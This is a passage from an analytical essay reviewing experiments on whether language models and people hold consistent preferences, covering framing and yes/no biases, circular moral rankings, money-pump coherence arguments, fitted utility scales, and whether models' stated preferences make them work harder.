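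Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B, which Wang and Zhang class as the pro-social option, in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The share rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's. These percentages count refusals as answers. Without refusals, the overall figures are 4.5% and 76.5%.

An effect this large shows that the wording of a prompt can determine what a group of AI agents does. It is weaker evidence of incoherence, because the best choice depends on what everyone else will do, and a text that everyone reads is evidence about that. If an agent cares about others and expects the second version to persuade many people to choose B, it has a reason to choose B. The second version also doesn't explicitly state that people who choose A survive if A wins. A cleaner test would tell the models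 how likely B is to reach half the votes. Wang and Zhang had no human sample, so we don't know whether people would switch less.

### "Likely" instead of 70%

Ordinary prompts seldom state exact odds. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose when the odds are given in words instead of numbers. They first measured what probability each of seven models attached to each of 14 phrases. If a model was equally willing to take a 70% chance of a prize and a "likely" chance of the same prize, they counted "likely" as 70% for that model. They then gave the models 35 choices between lotteries, first with the odds in numbers and then with the closest matching phrases.

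The models' general attitude to risk mostly changed little, but their loss aversion and their weighting of probabilities shifted considerably. Larger models shifted less. Random sampling can't explain the shifts, because the models made each choice 256 times.

The shifts may be weaker evidence about the models' preferences than they seem. Even when probabilities were given as numbers, prospect theory fit two of the seven models too poorly for their parameters to mean much. The matching step also compared a known chance with a vague one, and a model that tends to avoid unknown odds would treat "likely" as worse than the probability it assigns to the word. The match could then fail in a choice where both options use phrases. Wang and colleagues do not claim that people would do better, since they had no comparable human data and people also disagree about what such phrases mean.

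People share some of this sensitivity to wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt included a cue associated with pleasure, such as buying a special treat, as when it included a practical cue. People's choices shift in the same direction.

### Yes, no and what lies underneath

In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared language models with people more directly by giving moral dilemmas to both, with 285 participants in one study and 490 in another. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to yes/no questions, while people had no such tendency. Rephrasing a question could therefore change a model's decision about the same physical action. The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, but this is an exaggerated form of a human bias.

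Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gives a simple way to separate what a model favours from how it likes to answer. Ask whether it approves of an action, and separately whether it opposes it. Let p₁ be the probability that it says "yes" to the first question and p₂ the probability that it says "no" to the second. Both answers favour the action, so

lean towards the action = p₁ + p₂ − 1

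pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂.

A model with p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.9 leans slightly towards the action (0.2) but is strongly biased towards answering "no" (−0.6), so either question alone would have given the wrong impression.

Huang used more elaborate versions of this on ten recent models and 20 dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking off had a pull of −0.91, where −1 is the most extreme possible. Most of this came from the word "no" and the rest from its position on the page. The largest pulls shrank in most cases where a model reasoned substantially, but reasoning didn't remove every kind of pull. One newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, looked almost unbiased when it answered yes or no without reasoning. With neutral labels such as A and B, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whichever way the question was phrased. Reversing the question alone would not have revealed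 this.

The models' judgments were nevertheless fairly stable. Decisions they gave in their own words, as classified by another model, closely matched their numerical ratings of the same actions, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The pulls were also strongest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided. Much of the yes/no inconsistency therefore seems to come from the answer format, and researchers can avoid it by letting the model answer in its own words.

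### When averaging invents a ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each group of seven descriptions had one for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, which made 21 pairs. Each model judged the pairs at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models.

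In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted the model's majority choices on every pair. That is far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choices are transitive. But there were only eight sets in which the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair. Wasson and colleagues also considered whether a model might be drawing at random from several rankings, as a person might if their priorities varied with mood. Only 13 sets fitted that description.

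Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok judged a driver who deliberately runs over a squirrel the worst of seven wrongdoers. With the order reversed, it ranked the driver sixth and judged the worst to be a man who cancels a blind date as soon as he sees the woman.

Averaging hid these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study also put those two first and last. But for at least three of the models, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

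Averaging a model's answers over the order of the options can hide inconsistent choices. Suppose that in one order a model judges X worse than Y 90% of the time, Y worse than Z 90% of the time, and X worse than Z only 40% of the time. In the other order, the figures are 40%, 40% and 90%. Each set of choices is circular, and the circles run in opposite directions. The averages are all 65%, which gives a consistent ranking of X, Y, Z from worst to best. A utility scale that researchers fit to averaged answers could look coherent for the same reason.

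This evidence against the models is weaker than it first appears. A single swap between two nearly tied descriptions counts as a changed ranking, and near-ties should be common because the descriptions in each set were of similar severity. All five models also answered without reasoning. But near-ties can't easily explain a result like Grok's, where changing the order reversed most of the ranking.

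### A test for a stable preference

Running the same prompt many times shows how much of the variation is random sampling, and averaging over those runs removes it. Averaging over both orders removes a constant attraction to one position. Neither kind of averaging shows that a preference was there to begin with. A better test has three steps:

1. Present the same choice in versions that vary the order, the labels and the wording separately, and run each version many times.
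2. In each version, improve one of the options little by little until the model switches to it, and record the switching point.
3. Correct for order and labels, then compare the switching points across wordings. Check also whether the preferences from half the wordings predict the choices in the other half.

If a model has a stable preference, swapping the options will move its switching point back and forth around the same place, and a moderate improvement to the other option will make it switch in every version. Without a stable preference, the switching points will still differ widely between wordings after correcting for option order, or some versions may have no switching point. Gemma 4 would pass this test and Llama 3.1 8B would fail it, based on the evidence from Buchanan and Foster's three wordings.

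The wordings must really be equivalent, and those in the voting experiment are not. Moral choices have no return to raise a point at a time, but an experimenter could vary the severity of the wrongs instead. Wasson and colleagues compared wrongs of similar severity, for which order has the most influence. If a model's answer still changed with the order when one wrong was trivial and the other grave, it would be hard to argue that the model was weighing them.

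People would also be somewhat inconsistent on this test. The students Tversky and Kahneman tested gave noticeably different prices for the same gambles in two sessions, so the test should also be run on people before anyone concludes that a model's preferences are less stable than a person's.

### Training a preference in

Buchanan and Foster also changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the unstable price of risk, by training it to have a chosen β. One version had a target of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and the other had a target of 0.0045. On portfolios outside the training data, the measured values were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Both versions also treated identical portfolios almost equally wherever they appeared.

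Learning the preference did not guarantee that steadiness. In an earlier attempt, Buchanan and Foster trained mainly for the right trade-off between risk and return. The nearly risk-neutral version learned the trade-off but scored only 0.36 on ignoring a useless third option. This rose to 0.95 after they added explicit penalties for responding to position and to useless options. The more cautious version improved from 0.59 to 0.80, but its rankings became circular in five of 120 tests.

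An owner can therefore train a model to have a particular attitude to risk, but she has to train it separately to ignore irrelevant details, and she can only do that for details she has thought of. Both versions were trained and tested only on portfolio questions, so the same training might not improve the model's choices between suppliers or medical treatments.

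## Whether being exploited makes an agent consistent

Buchanan and Foster had to train their model separately to ignore useless options and positions on the page. A long-standing argument about advanced AI, known as a coherence argument, implies that such flaws should disappear without anyone targeting them. It holds that an inconsistent agent loses money, time or something else it values, so a capable agent will become consistent to stop the losses. Omohundro made an early version of this argument when he predicted that self-improving AI would remove its own vulnerabilities.

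If being exploited does make an agent consistent, the inconsistencies of today's models are temporary. We can also test this claim on people, who have long suffered losses because of their inconsistencies.

### A money pump with prices

Preference reversals are a convenient example. Suppose a woman would choose a safe bet over a long shot, but values the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. She has $20 and a ticket for the long shot when a trader makes her three offers:

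| Step | Trade | Her cash | She holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $20.00 | long shot |
| 1 | She swaps the long shot for the safe bet, which she prefers | $20.00 | safe bet |
| 2 | She sells the safe bet for $3.60, more than she thinks it is worth | $23.60 | no bet |
| 3 | She buys the long shot for $4.90, less than she thinks it is worth | $18.70 | long shot |

She has the same ticket as before and $1.30 less. Each trade looked like an improvement to her, so she will accept the same offers again unless she notices the pattern. After 15 rounds she has 50 cents left.

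The trader needs her to buy the long shot for about the same price she would sell it for, and many people won't. If she would sell it for $5 but pay only $3.40 for it, the trader would lose at least ten cents a round. One departure from the expected-utility model can therefore protect a person from the consequences of another departure.

To get from this example to a prediction about AI, the argument needs four claims:

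1. If an agent violates any of the axioms, someone can lead it through trades that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Highly capable AI agents will not let this happen to them.
3. An agent that satisfies all the axioms behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Knowing this helps us to predict what the agent will do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the third claim. Critics have challenged the other three.

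### Avoiding the loss without a complete ranking

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk a certain loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Some theorems about betting do concern certain losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

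Defenders of the axioms therefore need a separate money-pump argument for each one. Johan Gustafsson published the fullest set in 2022. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so they depend heavily on his argument for completeness. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that this argument shows only that an agent with incomplete preferences may end up with a sure loss, not that it must.

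Suppose an AI agent manages a charity's budget and has a plan that would teach 100 people to read. It has no preference between this plan and one that would help ten people live to sixty, and it still has none if the reading plan would teach 101 people. So it doesn't consider the original plans equally good, because if it did, the extra reader would make it prefer the reading plan. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

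Now someone offers to swap the reading plan for the health plan, and then to swap the health plan for one that would teach only 90 people to read. The agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, ten fewer people will learn to read, and it will have gained nothing in return.

Thornley proposes that the agent never accept an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the plan for 100 readers, the agent refuses the plan for 90 and keeps the health plan. It avoids the loss and never has to act against its preferences. But it still has no complete ranking, so it can't be an expected-utility maximiser. Sami Petersen later formalised this reply with a rule for sequences of choices that protects such agents from money pumps.

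The rule requires memory. An agent that starts each session without a record of its earlier trades could accept one swap on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The rule also requires some foresight, because if the health plan unexpectedly falls through, the agent may have to settle for 90 readers. Thornley replies that such a loss comes from ignorance, not from a defect in the agent's preferences. Over time, the rule also makes the agent behave somewhat more like an expected-utility maximiser. After the first swap, it acts as though it preferred the health plan to the plan for 90 readers, and each further option it turns down restricts it in the same way.

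### Values without an exchange rate

An agent could have gaps in its preferences because its values have no common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that human values are often like this. Its example is a person who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may judge each country clearly on freedom and on security and still be unable to rank them overall.

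Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling such decisions in three steps. A person judges the options by each of her values, combines the judgements as far as she can, and then chooses. Representing her with a utility function assumes that she can always combine them fully. They cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and add that many decision theorists no longer think rationality requires completeness. On this view, it is enough that a person could fill in the missing comparisons without contradicting the ones she has already made.

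If an AI system acting on her behalf had a complete ranking of the two countries, it might steer her towards one before she had formed a preference. It may therefore be worth leaving gaps in the system's preferences. Some researchers also hope to use such gaps to make AI systems accept being shut down.

Gaps in preferences create a separate difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a person can keep the fruit she has or take a coin flip. On heads she gains three apples and loses two oranges, and on tails she loses two apples and gains three oranges. She can't rank either result against what she has now. The usual way to extend expected utility to incomplete preferences is to give her a set of utility functions, each with a different exchange rate between apples and oranges, and to say that she prefers an option if it has higher expected utility under all of them. On average the flip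 gains her half an apple and half an orange, so she should take it at any exchange rate, even though she prefers neither result to what she has now.

A principle called Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one gamble to another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, and proposes giving up independence. An agent that violates completeness may therefore have good reason to violate independence too.

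### Losses that nobody collects

Even where an inconsistency could make an agent lose something, preventing the loss may not be worth the trouble. The philosopher Adam Bales points out that someone can run a money pump only if they know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to trade. Most exploitation works in other ways. A fraudster lies to the victim, and a well-informed investor profits from someone who knows less. An agent that satisfied every axiom could still lose out in both ways.

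Consistency also takes effort that an agent or its developers could put into something else, such as learning more about the stock market. For many utility functions, consistency is computationally intractable, according to work that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. An agent with such a function would have to choose between approximating it and obeying the axioms with less regard for what the agent wants.

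Bales gives company boards as an example of successful agents that can have circular preferences. Suppose three directors are ranking projects from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many boards still decide by majority vote, despite fierce competition between companies.

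He also notes that even the best available argument for continuity doesn't show that violators face a certain loss. It shows that some of them would pay a fixed sum, such as a penny, to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a bad outcome. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants in return.

Markets may also protect inconsistent agents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention an argument by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv that competition eliminates traders who live off money pumps. For example, traders could undercut each other. If one trader takes $1.30 from a customer each round, a rival can win her business by taking $1.20, and so on until little profit remains.

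Bales still expects losses to push AI systems towards the expected-utility model, mostly in situations that the systems often meet. This claim is much weaker than the prediction that a capable agent will satisfy all the axioms, but it is easier to believe.

### Shah's objection and Grace's reply

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence is uninformative because any behaviour fits some utility function. Even a robot that just twitches on the floor is coherent if its utility function gives 1 to making exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So we can't deduce from coherence alone that an AI system will pursue goals in the world, let alone dangerous ones.

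Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but thinks it settles less than people suppose. An argument can change how likely a behaviour is without ruling any behaviour out. She also distinguishes an agent's behaviour from the internal preferences that produce it. Even if an outsider can invent a utility function that fits the behaviour, an agent whose actual preferences conflict still has a reason to change them.

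In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will come only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes classes she can't attend. The assistant might have wanted this exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants her to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is failing by its own standards.

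According to Grace, under this pressure the agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it, or more consistent agents may outcompete it. She expects corrections to be modest. If an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes demands fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve rather than develop a desire for one strange sequence of trades.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists what an agent needs before it will correct an inconsistency in its preferences. It has to detect the inconsistency, face a realistic loss large enough to deserve attention, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its preferences. The third condition is easy to overlook. Someone who approved of every trade in a money pump could conclude that losing the money was fine.

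These conditions make the argument much more plausible, but it now depends on how strong the force toward consistency is, which philosophy can't answer. Grace concedes that this force hasn't made people consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that they still insist on their answers to the Allais problem. She adds that computers have quickly managed things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer, so the human record doesn't settle what will happen to machines.

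### Pumping people on purpose

The most direct test is to run a money pump on people and see whether they change. Chu and Chu did this in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), using bets like those in the table above. When a participant's choice conflicted with the prices she had set, she had to go through the losing trades. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and that they also did so with new pairs of bets.

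In later experiments, the lesson transferred further. Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren reported in 2003 that people who had been through the pump made fewer reversals even in imaginary choices, where they could lose nothing. This held for gambles over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar results just by explaining money pumps with made-up examples, so people didn't need to lose real money to learn.

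This is the best human evidence for the coherence argument. However, the main change was that people lowered their prices for long shots, and they did this outside the preference-reversal task too. A person who lowers her price for every long shot will make fewer reversals, but she may have learned a rule of thumb about long shots without forming a more consistent ranking of gambles.

Chu and Chu's participants also lost money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. Loomes and colleagues point out that this seldom happens in ordinary life. The closest most people come to an open money pump is a confidence trick, and they protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, that work just as well for someone with circular preferences.

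### What experienced traders learn

Markets put people under a milder and more common kind of pressure. The economist John List studied its effect on people who trade sportscards. In such experiments, each person receives one of two goods at random and may swap it for the other. If owning a good didn't change how much people valued it, about half would want to swap, but typically far fewer do. In 2003 List reported that the most experienced dealers didn't show this reluctance. The traders who had overcome it usually made six or more trades a month and had been trading for several years. A year later he reported that experienced dealers also traded mugs and chocolate bars freely, though they didn't deal in either.

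People who don't mind parting with their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. List (2011) separated this selection effect from the effect of experience by giving people market experience in a field experiment, reported in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* He found that experience alone can eliminate the anomaly.

It is less clear what the traders learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that the second matters more. If so, dealers may have become comfortable with trading without changing how they rank the goods.

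Experience in the sportscard market also doesn't remove every inconsistency. In 2002, List found that even professional dealers could value a set of cards less after he added more cards to it, which is a more basic mistake than reluctance to swap.

Some apparent learning in laboratory markets may be imitation. In a second-price auction with many buyers, the second-highest bid sets the price, so the price is higher than most bids. If buyers move their bids towards the prices they see, bids will rise. When people are selling, the second-lowest offer sets the price, so the same imitation makes offers fall. The gap between buying and selling prices then shrinks even if nobody has corrected a mistake. Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler tested this by auctioning coffee mugs in groups of ten. The gap shrank in second-price auctions, but when they used the ninth price, buying prices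 fell and selling prices rose.

### Errors that cost nothing

Loomes and colleagues designed a market to avoid this problem. They divided 175 students into groups of five or seven, and the middle bid or offer in each group set the price. The students bought and sold two bets, a safer one with an 81% chance of £4 and a riskier one with a 19% chance of £18. They repeated each auction six times and, once all the auctions were over, chose between the bets.

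By the sixth round, the gap between buying and selling had shrunk so much that it was no longer statistically significant in market prices, though it remained significant among individual students. Preference reversals did not become less common:

| Students whose choice and prices conflicted | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selling: chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 49 | 42 |
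| Selling: chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 10 | 19 |
| Selling: total | 59 | 61 |
| Buying: chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | 39 | 41 |
| Buying: chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher | 10 | 12 |
| Buying: total | 49 | 53 |

In the selling auctions, the market price of the long shot fell from 1.62 to 1.27 times that of the safer bet. As a result, some students stopped making the usual mistake, but others began making the opposite one. As many students as before contradicted themselves, though counting only the usual mistake would have suggested progress.

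The theory that Loomes and colleagues were testing helps to explain why a market corrects some errors and leaves others. An error costs a bidder money only when the market price falls between her bid and what the bet is worth to her. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to a student and the market price turns out to be £4. If she bids £4.50, she buys the bet for £1 more than it is worth to her, and she may bid less next time. If she bids £3.80, she has also bid too much, but she doesn't buy the bet, so she loses nothing.

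This experiment put only weak pressure on the students. They went through six rounds of each auction in about an hour, and they knew that only one of their decisions would count for payment. More rounds might have reduced the reversals. But in much of ordinary life, people also get only occasional and indirect feedback on their choices.

Higher stakes alone don't make people's choices consistent. Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated preference reversals in a Las Vegas casino, where people gambled with their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). In the Allais experiments, real payment reduced inconsistency only a little at most, and larger imaginary prizes increased it.

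One reason may be that experimenters normally pay people for each answer separately. The two bets in a typical pair had about the same expected value, so a person who chose the safe bet lost nothing on average, however large the sums. Her high price for the long shot cost her nothing unless it made her miss a good sale. The contradiction between her choice and her price would cost her money only if somebody linked the two answers, as Chu and Chu did.

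### The pressure on AI systems

Most training also scores answers separately. As with inherited biases, it should remove an inconsistency only where the inconsistency lowers a score, so some kinds should disappear and others survive:

| Inconsistency | Would training penalise it? |
|---|---|
| Going round in circles within a task | Yes, because it wastes time or money |
| Choosing an option that is worse in every respect | Yes, if the score depends on the outcome |
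| Changing a decision when the wording changes | Only if one of the decisions scores lower |
| Preferring X to Y in one task and Y to X in another | Usually not, if both choices score equally well |
| Choosing arbitrarily between options it cannot rank | No, unless the scorer ranks them |

A delivery program that drove around Omohundro's circle of cities would soon lose reward for wasting fuel. But an assistant that recommends security over freedom to one user and freedom over security to another may please both and never receive a lower score.

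Training can also reward an agent for departing from the rational-agent model. *Absolutist AI* argues that coherence arguments fail for systems trained never to break certain rules, whatever the consequences, because those arguments assume that reward depends only on the value of outcomes. Suppose a sales agent loses reward whenever it lies, even if the lie wins a large contract. Refusing to lie, however large the contract, may conflict with the continuity axiom, but it earns more reward than lying. Later training that rewarded only sales could still gradually remove the rule.

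So far, training has not removed circular choices from language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found statistically significant violations of a form of transitivity in every combination of model and data set it tested. A single ranking with independent random noise could not account for the violations in any of these combinations. These results don't show how much harm the violations would do in use, or whether they shrink as models improve.

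Developers could put far more pressure on a model to be consistent than people face. They could put money pumps into training, run them millions of times and link the model's answers across tasks it would otherwise treat separately. The model also doesn't need to notice its inconsistency or try to remove it, since developers can adjust its weights themselves.

Exploiters may also have more reason to look for flaws in AI agents. A flaw that lets a trader take $1.30 from one shopper is hardly worth finding, but if a million shopping assistants run on the same model, it could be worth $1.3 million a round. Competition between traders might eventually reduce the profit, as Laibson and Yariv's argument implies, but the agents' owners could lose a lot of money first. They would then have a strong incentive to demand a correction.

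Such a correction need not make the agent an expected-utility maximiser. It could learn to discount long shots, follow Thornley's rule or refuse a stranger's third offer in a row, and any of these could stop the money pump. To find out which it had learned, a developer could train it on money pumps that use bets, then examine its choices between suppliers or medical treatments, where no trader is trying to exploit it. If it had learned only a rule about bets or traders, its old inconsistencies should still appear in those choices.

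## Whether more capable models behave more like single-goal agents

If losses push agents towards consistency, and more capable agents are better at avoiding losses, then more capable AI systems should be more coherent. Ge and colleagues' reasoning models seem to fit this prediction, since they chose between simple gambles much as an expected-value maximiser would. But each of those choices took only one answer, while arguments about dangerous AI usually concern a system that pursues the same goal through thousands of steps. The evidence on that kind of coherence is much more mixed. Researchers have also used the word "coherence" for several different things, so some of their results conflict less than they seem to.

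### GPT-3.5 on the budget line

An early test used the budget-line method, on which Dutch adults had averaged 0.88 out of 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods in each of 25 rounds with changing prices. The goods were payments that depended on chance, money now or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. The model went through each set of 25 rounds 100 times. The researchers also gave the tasks to a sample of people in the United States. These are the average efficiency scores:

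| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choice from 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people and came closer to expected utility in the risk task. Expected utility gives two equally likely payments a weight of 0.5 each. GPT-3.5 gave the better payment a weight of 0.508, and people gave it 0.618.

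The original wording stated how many units one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues gave the same information as the number of points one unit would cost, the model's scores dropped. In the sharing task, it even tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive. People's scores also fell in some tasks, but by less. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model may have fallen back on phrases common in its training text, such as a 50–50 split.

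GPT-3.5's choices fitted a utility function almost perfectly, but only when the question was in its usual form. The experiment tested one model, so it can't show whether coherence rises with capability.

### Fitting a utility scale to a model's answers

*Utility Engineering* addressed that question with preference elicitation, asking each model for many pairwise choices and fitting a utility scale to the answers. The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times and always presented the outcomes in both orders.

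The fitted scale gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model may answer differently on different occasions. The probability that it prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 0.5 and x is 1 point higher, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If x is 2 points higher, it should do so 98% of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which to ask about, concentrating on outcomes with similar estimated utilities. The researchers then checked how well the scale predicted choices that they had not used to fit it.

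The scale fitted better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences among three outcomes also became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

These two results show only that a model's choices fit a ranking. The researchers also tested whether the models valued lotteries at their expected utility. More capable models came closer to doing so, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the utility they assigned to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of the utilities they assigned to individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's estimated odds.

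More capable models also placed more value on situations that were likely to lead to good outcomes. When the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so that working hard made a promotion less likely, this pattern disappeared.

Finally, the researchers asked questions without listed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities predict more than answers of "A" or "B", though even the largest models often named something else.

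### What the fitted scale can hide

The researchers treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders of the options gives 50–50 whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap.

Averaging over orders is more controversial. In close comparisons, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice, and cites as support that averaging made the scale predict choices better. That is a reasonable explanation for near-ties. But Buchanan and Foster found that position also decided some choices between options that really differed, and Wasson and colleagues found that averaging can produce a ranking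 that differs from the ranking in either order. Such a ranking could also predict choices well, so good predictions don't establish that the indifference interpretation is right.

The rate of circular preferences depends heavily on the list of outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are evenly spaced on the scale, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts circular preferences about 0.05% of the time if neighbouring outcomes are 2 points apart, and 22% of the time if they are a quarter of a point apart. A list that includes both a kayak and an asteroid strike contains many easy comparisons, which may be why Wasson and colleagues found so much more inconsistency when they compared wrongs of similar severity. Larger models still did better than smaller ones on the same list, so the improvement is real, but the 1% figure is little evidence of how often circular preferences occur in closer decisions.

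The researchers checked whether the scale holds up when the presentation changes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels, typing errors and reworded questions. They also changed little when the question came after long records of programming work. The scale is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. However, a few extreme outcomes can keep a correlation high even if many comparisons between outcomes of similar utility change.

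A good fit would not make a model a single-goal agent either. A system that cared about only one thing would be indifferent between most pairs on the list, but the most capable models had the most definite preferences across the whole range.

### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

People usually make an effort to get what they badly want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of preferences elicited from language models. They first fitted utility scales for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The scales covered policies and numbers of lives saved, with the lives divided by nationality, religion or animal species. The scales predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

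The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one prompt the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome either prompt had offered. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

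| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Exhortation to do well | No exhortation | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The first figure was not statistically distinguishable from 50%, and the preferred outcome produced no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The exhortation produced a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28. It also made the failure reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. Judges in this experiment tended to favour longer entries, so the 76.8% may partly reflect length, but the exhortation clearly changed what the models wrote.

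The 51.2% win rate alone would be weak evidence that the preferences don't motivate the models. If writing well has no downside for a model, an expected-utility maximiser should do its best for any outcome it likes at all, and most of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives. Its writing for high-ranked outcomes would then win about half the comparisons, as it did for these models.

But the models wrote no better when the prompt named a preferred outcome than when it named none, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 people. They could have written better, since the exhortation improved their essays. The preferred outcome still made no difference when Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason before writing. These results make it unlikely that the fitted utilities gave the models a motive to write well.

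A model might also ignore the offer because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. But the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which is evidence against this explanation. They may, though, have been reacting only to words that their training taught them to avoid, not to what would happen if they won. Either way, describing consequences in a prompt can affect a model's work.

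People also fail to act on the preferences they state, as when someone who planned to wait for a larger sum takes the smaller one when the day comes. Temptation is one obvious thing that could compete with her stated preference. A competing motive is harder to identify for the models, which had shown that they could write better and had no obvious reason not to.

Zhou and Ackerman had no human group, so we don't know how much people and models differ. Researchers could compare them directly by asking people to rank charities, then having them write for a prize that goes to a charity near the top or the bottom of their list. It would be surprising if people wrote no better to save a thousand lives than for nothing, but less surprising if they wrote only slightly better for one good charity than for another.

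The fitted utilities may still predict decisions that don't require effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and others in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The museum question doesn't require effort either, since a model only has to name a painting. An AI agent that allocated a charity's budget could therefore favour some nationalities over others, even if the same preference never made it work harder. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models. Their writing task also gave models no way to bring about a preferred outcome except by working harder.

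### A survey of intelligence and coherence

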